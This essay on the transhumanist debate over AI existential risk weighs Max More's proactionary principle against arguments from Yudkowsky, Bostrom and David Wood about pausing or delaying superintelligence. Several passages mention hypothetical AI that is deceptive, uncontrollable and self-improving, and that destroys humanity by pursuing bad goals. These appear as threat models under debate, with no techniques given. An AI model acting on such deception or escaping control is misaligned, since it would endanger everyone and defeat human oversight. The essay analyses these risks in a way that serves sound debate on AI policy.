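In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, as Bailey (2023) noted in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted to shut the work down altogether, even if that meant destroying rogue data centres by airstrike.

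More answered with the essay "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". "The 6-month moratorium is a terrible idea", he wrote, and tougher measures were "even worse". The transhumanist philosopher Lincoln Cannon summarises his reasons in *AI Apocalypse*. Several repeat the reply to Joy: China and Russia would not comply and might use the pause to catch up, and a halt would set back medicine and life extension. A newer argument was that if chips keep improving while training stops, the resulting "hardware overhang" lets laboratories make a sudden jump when training resumes. More thought that steady progress might be safer.

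He added that people had wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries. Bailey's article is largely a list of such failures, starting with Bertrand Russell's three-to-one odds against human survival in 1963. These failures are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they can't show that extinction is impossible, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it.

More also doubted that a superintelligence would want to harm people. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the principle does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Moravec's passage about robots bidding up the price of energy and space, which Joy had quoted 23 years earlier, describes this problem. The principle also assumes that the stronger party would rather trade than take.

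More accepted some restraints in 2023. He opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, wanted reasonable transparency, and favoured special-purpose AI over general AI. The last was a large concession, because the leading laboratories were trying to build general AI. He took the argument further that June in *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*.

### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Vita-More and the researcher Anders Sandberg held an online debate about the future of AI. All four had been members of the Extropians' mailing list, where Yudkowsky was once enthusiastic about superintelligence. He now holds the view stated in the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Giulio Prisco, who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", reports that More repeated the argument from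 serial extinction almost unchanged. The argument is that everyone alive is dying of ageing, and that artificial general intelligence could help to prevent it.

Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary whose details deserve some caution, gives more of the exchange. More argued that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom. He also asked why AIs with different training and starting points should all turn against people. Some, he suggested, might make trade-offs or settle for good enough results. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, looks the same to you as a machine with one.

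Yudkowsky's plan for enforcement is harder for More to dismiss than Joy's was. The United States and China would agree to ban superintelligence and to bomb the data centres of any country that tried to build it. That requires the consent of two governments, whereas More had pictured needing the consent of six billion people. Inspectors could also find violators more easily, because the largest AI systems need enormous buildings full of specialised chips, while the weapons Joy feared need only knowledge. Sandberg thought that treaties have real force, but pointed out that monitoring will get harder as AI becomes smaller and more efficient. A peace that depends on air strikes is also close to what More had meant by a frightening dystopia.

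More and Yudkowsky are closer on enhancement than they seem. Yudkowsky had "some hope" for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. Vita-More also argued for merging with AI. Yudkowsky would stop AI while work on enhancement goes on, but More would not. Yudkowsky thought the panelists disagreed in their predictions, not their values. More had attributed his disagreement with Joy to both, but neither Mindplex nor Stellar Moments reports him repeating that survival alone is not enough.

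### How near is the danger?

More has also come to expect less of AI in the short run. He published two essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, on the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve so quickly that people can no longer foresee what follows. In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (June 2025), he argued that old business systems, company structures, regulation and distrust delay every new technology, as they delayed the benefits of electricity and the personal computer. He expected progress to surge but not explode. He also doubted that a machine with human-level intelligence would soon become vastly more intelligent, since thinking faster is not enough to solve harder problems.

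The second essay, *The Non-Singular Singularity*, followed in August. In a line quoted in a reader's comment, More asked whether people could keep accelerating change and still avoid an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. This question is closer to Yudkowsky's worry than More's polemics suggest. When another reader objected that American productivity had grown more slowly since 1985 than before, More appears to have replied, agreeing that AI had not yet changed the trend.

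Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubted large language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. According to Stellar Moments, More said in the January debate that the models were running into limits of scale and data and had done nothing truly novel.

The remark about novelty no longer holds, because AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems. More himself acknowledged in his conversation with Prisco that AI was helping with mathematical proofs.

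His doubts about self-improvement are harder to judge, because success at solving problems that somebody else has set does not show how soon machines will invent better ways to build AI.

More's brakes will probably slow the spread of AI through the economy. But they do little to slow a laboratory training its next system, and the disaster Yudkowsky fears could begin there.

More's scepticism that superintelligence will arrive soon also weakens his argument that waiting for it is deadly. In July 2026, the non-profit AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at once and end ageing, the fourteen-year delay would lead to 420 million deaths, at about 30 million a year. If it would not have cured ageing before 2040 anyway, the delay would cause none of those deaths.

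## Does the principle still work when a mistake cannot be undone?

The deaths that a delay would cause have to be weighed against the chance that going ahead ends humanity. Some transhumanists who shared most of More's hopes for technology thought his principle dealt badly with that risk. Their position, risk-first caution, is that preventing existential catastrophe takes priority over getting the benefits of new technology sooner.

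### Why trial and error fails

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* made the basic argument in 2002, two years before the first version of More's principle. People learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and failures like Chernobyl by suffering them and then changing their habits and institutions. Nobody can learn that way from a disaster that kills everyone, so Bostrom thought that seeing what happens, limiting the damage and drawing lessons would not work for such risks. He called instead for a "proactive approach", meaning foresight, decisive preventive action and a willingness to bear its moral and economic costs, which is nearly the opposite of what More would soon call proactionary.

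The argument also conflicted with the Extropians' politics. Everyone benefits from protection against extinction, including people who paid nothing, so markets may supply too little of this public good. Bostrom added that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. More put his hopes in industry standards and ethical investors, and feared a global regulator.

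More also wanted proven threats to take priority over hypothetical ones, but nobody can prove an extinction threat by pointing to an earlier case. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on their best estimate from the knowledge they have.

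Evidence still matters on this view, and people can sometimes get it without running the risk. Bostrom discusses the fear that a particle accelerator might set off a process that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays collide in nature with far more energy than the accelerators of the time could produce, which is one reason for reassurance. The designers of a superintelligence have no such natural record to consult.

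Experiments can also turn up dangers nobody was looking for. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every infected animal. It also killed half the vaccinated ones, which counts against More's hope that defences would keep up with new weapons. The strain does not affect humans, but Bostrom noted a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

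Bostrom and More agreed, though, that humanity should be able to develop into something more than human. Bostrom's list of existential disasters includes what he called "crunches", in which human life continues but that development becomes impossible. Giving up the necessary technologies for good would therefore count as an existential disaster. Risk-first caution supports delay and care, but gives little support to giving up the technologies permanently.

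### "Someone who can never really be hurt"

Yudkowsky used this kind of argument against More's own text on 8 November 2005, less than six hours after More posted it to the mailing list. He was answering another subscriber, Hal Finney, who supported the principle but doubted it would work as written. Finney pointed out that forecasts built from imagined scenarios are prone to bias. He also expected that the bias More saw at the FDA would keep regulators too cautious whatever the official policy. As a "toy example", he imagined a system in which regulators would profit from the technologies they approved and pay for any harm.

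Yudkowsky agreed about the forecasts and added another bias, which he called defensibility. People do a cost-benefit analysis to calm their anxiety or escape blame, and anyone can produce one by putting numbers on their ignorance. Avoiding the catastrophe is much harder because it takes knowledge. He wrote that he learned this after producing a careful analysis of risks and benefits and then realising that nature "would have gone ahead and killed you anyway". Much of More's procedure has the same weakness. Review panels, devil's advocates and published forecasts make a decision easier to defend, but they do not guarantee that anyone understands the machine.

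Yudkowsky took More's side on medicines. Humanity survives 55 million deaths every year, he wrote, so it makes sense to weigh a drug's side effects against the lives it saves. Following the proactionary principle would occasionally kill a few thousand people in public view, while following the precautionary principle would kill many more without anyone noticing.

He thought extinction was different, and compared the human species to a person who does not age but can still die in an accident. Sooner or later, such a person will die in one. Similarly, once extinction becomes possible, humanity is doomed unless the "window of vulnerability" is short. He concluded that the proactionary principle is "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt".

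The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the risk of extinction is a constant 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then 0.995 to the power *t*, or about 61 per cent for 100 years and 8 per cent for 500. Halving the yearly risk raises the 500-year figure only to 29 per cent. But if the danger ends after 20 years, the chance of surviving it is 90 per cent, even at the original rate.

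So it matters a great deal how long the danger lasts, and waiting does not shorten it. If nuclear weapons or engineered viruses keep the yearly risk at 0.5 per cent, a society that stands still faces that risk every year. Yudkowsky was then working for the Singularity Institute, which hoped that a safe superintelligence would end the danger. More could accept this arithmetic and still argue for going faster, provided that the new technology does end the danger.

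### A 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone

The wording of More's November 2005 text allows a more exact test than Yudkowsky's remark about creeds does. Suppose a new technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which is an expected loss of eight million lives. Otherwise it would save a million lives a year, and a few years of testing would remove the danger.

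Before officials can consider ordering the tests, they face the same obstacle as with the invented drug, because More's principle allows restrictions only for harms of "significant probability". His text fits at least three readings of that phrase.

| Reading of "significant probability" | If the 0.1% comes from measured frequencies | If the 0.1% is expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Above a fixed figure, such as 1% | No restriction | No restriction |
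| Backed by solid evidence | Restriction possible | No restriction |
| Large enough to matter, given the severity | Restriction possible | Restriction possible |

Officials who ask for solid evidence can act on a small risk that large trials have measured, but they can hardly ever act on the risks of an unprecedented technology. More's burden of proof favours reading the principle as asking for such evidence, as does his 2013 remark about uncertainty and major policy changes.

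More's opening paragraph calls for proportionate measures, which favours weighing probability against severity. On that reading, officials could require up to eight years of testing before the lives lost to delay exceeded the expected loss of eight million. This is probably closest to what More intended, but a regulator who wanted to do nothing could quote the clause on restrictions just as accurately.

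Once officials get past that clause, two other provisions help them. Nobody adapts to extinction, so the discount for adaptation is zero, and More ranked irreversible effects above passing ones. However, he also gave priority to immediate and more certain threats, which can weaken their case. These rankings apply to any measure against side effects, including measures that restrict nobody. Even under the strictest reading, a government could pay for research into the danger or for defences against it. Those measures offer some protection, but not enough if only waiting would help.

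A fixed threshold also lets risks add up when officials decide one case at a time, because each approval looks reasonable under the rule. If they approve five such technologies a year because a 0.1 per cent risk is too small to count, they create a total risk of about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity has an 8 per cent chance of lasting 500 years.

A count of expected deaths also leaves out some of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky cared about. By that count, the certain loss of nine million people is worse than a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everyone. But humanity would recover from nine million deaths, about as many as occurred every two months in 2005, and would not recover from extinction. Whether this makes extinction worse than the deaths alone depends largely on whether people who do not yet exist should count.

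### How long is it worth waiting?

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He accepted that delay does harm, which seems to support More. While humanity delays settling other star systems, their energy goes to waste, and with it the chance of an enormous number of worthwhile lives. But a delay uses up only a small part of a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction takes away all of it. If that future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about that length. Real delays last years or decades, so almost any gain in safety would justify them.

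The conclusion depends on giving possible future people the same weight as the living, and it changes if later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 1 per cent, so a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies waiting about one year rather than ten million.

Some philosophers who care about the distant future also think Bostrom's priority is too narrow. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, rejects the assumption that nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi argue that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during this century, so people can improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing extinction. This weakens the claim that existential risk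 should come before everything else, but it doesn't justify haste, because acting hastily can also lock in bad institutions.

Bostrom later worked out what follows if only people now alive count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but refusing it is not safe either, just as waiting is not safe for humanity when about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky's book, writing that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. More made a similar case that January in the debate that Mindplex reported.

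In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching at once raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 97 per cent, because the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is then greater than 40.

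The startling figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. A longer average life does not make the gamble acceptable either. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and when he includes this kind of caution in his model, the best wait becomes longer.

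Launching later is also an option, and safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose the launch risk is 10 per cent, an invented figure. On Bostrom's assumptions, a living person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year, so waiting another year improves that person's prospects only if it cuts the launch risk by at least about 2.3 percentage points. For humanity as a whole, with a background extinction risk of 0.5 per cent a year, a cut of about 0.45 points is enough. A year of safety work that cut the risk by one point would therefore improve humanity's prospects but worsen those of people alive today.

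Bostrom's fuller models mostly recommend delays of less than ten years. The delay is short if safety improves very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, he would base the length of the pause on their results.

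One of Bostrom's variations weakens More's argument from serial extinction, because much of the urgency comes from assuming that nothing else will cure ageing. If people became confident that medicine without superintelligence would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to postpone launching superintelligence for 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to see it anyway.

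In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom did not withdraw his 2003 position. In his preface to the online version, he explains that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it out for length. In the discussion below the paper, he added that he would not endorse its viewpoint "all-things-considered" and regarded it as one component of a more plausible view. Häggström's worry is still reasonable, because people who want to hurry will remember the 97 per cent figure rather than the preface.

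### Harm and ruin

Some proactionaries thought the focus on disaster was a mistake from the start. Fuller, in his essay for IEET, called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it presents risk as a threat and overlooks the opportunity. More also stressed opportunity in his June 2023 essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", where he argued that precautionary regulation prevents trial and error and so reduces both learning and benefits. He borrowed a list of conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, all of which would supposedly have to hold before AI could destroy humanity. They include the AI having real intelligence and being uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself.

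David Wood, a futurist who shares More's hopes for advanced AI, replied within weeks in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He objected that More's essay left out the most promising course, developing AI carefully. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or rush in, but they can also look for a place to build a bridge.

Wood's objection about regulation is close to Yudkowsky's point about medicines. Wood agreed that letting people learn from their mistakes can be worthwhile when a failure is local and causes only "harm". When a failure could be global and cause "ruin", he instead wanted closer study of how AI could fail and of where regulation had worked in other industries. More's complaint about lost learning is much weaker when a failure could be global.

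Wood also criticised the arithmetic. Krishnan's list has eight conditions, and multiplying eight probabilities usually gives a small number. If each is 50 per cent, the product is 0.4 per cent. But Wood pointed out that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways, such as a design flaw, a hacker or an unforeseen interaction between systems, and the probabilities of these separate routes add up.

It makes sense to multiply the probabilities of the conditions along one route and, as long as the results are small, to roughly add the chances of different routes. Ten independent routes at 0.4 per cent each give a total of almost 4 per cent. Multiplication is also very sensitive to the inputs. If each of the eight conditions has a probability of 90 per cent, the product is 43 per cent. The conditions are probably related, since an AI that can improve itself and deceive people is also harder to control.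 Treating them as independent therefore makes the result too low.

On 26 June, More answered in a comment below Wood's article. He rejected the charge of binary thinking and pointed out that his essay had ended with measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, including product recalls, and through contracts and insurance. He wrote that the principle's presumption in favour of innovation does not mean that "no one should do anything to be cautious".

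He partly conceded the point about arithmetic. He admitted that he had been "uneasy" about multiplying and had ended up presenting his own list of obstacles to disaster without doing so. He still thought such a list suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but he agreed that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks and promised to clarify the point.

This concession is real but limited, because the estimate matters most for AI doom. That too could happen in more than one way. A superintelligence might pursue a badly chosen goal, or several systems might compete for resources until nothing was left for people, and the chances of these would also add up.

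Liability and insurance are sensible remedies for harm because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and an insurer can charge careless developers more. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so its owners lose no more from a disaster that kills a hundred million people than from one that just bankrupts it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim or hear it in court. Finney's idea of making regulators pay for the harm they allow has the same limit. The remedies More listed could still help indirectly, if lawsuits over smaller accidents forced developers to fix faults that might otherwise cause a larger one.

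More objected that a central department of AI would almost always regulate in the harmful way he had described. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example, and cited the economist Gordon Tullock on the incentives of public agencies. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that oversees it. Wood's reply that regulation "needn't be like that" is too brief to answer these objections. But More's complaint about nuclear power is that the agency was too strict, while a captured agency may well be too lenient. If the danger is extinction, leniency is the worse failure, and reducing it would take a regulator more independent of the industry.
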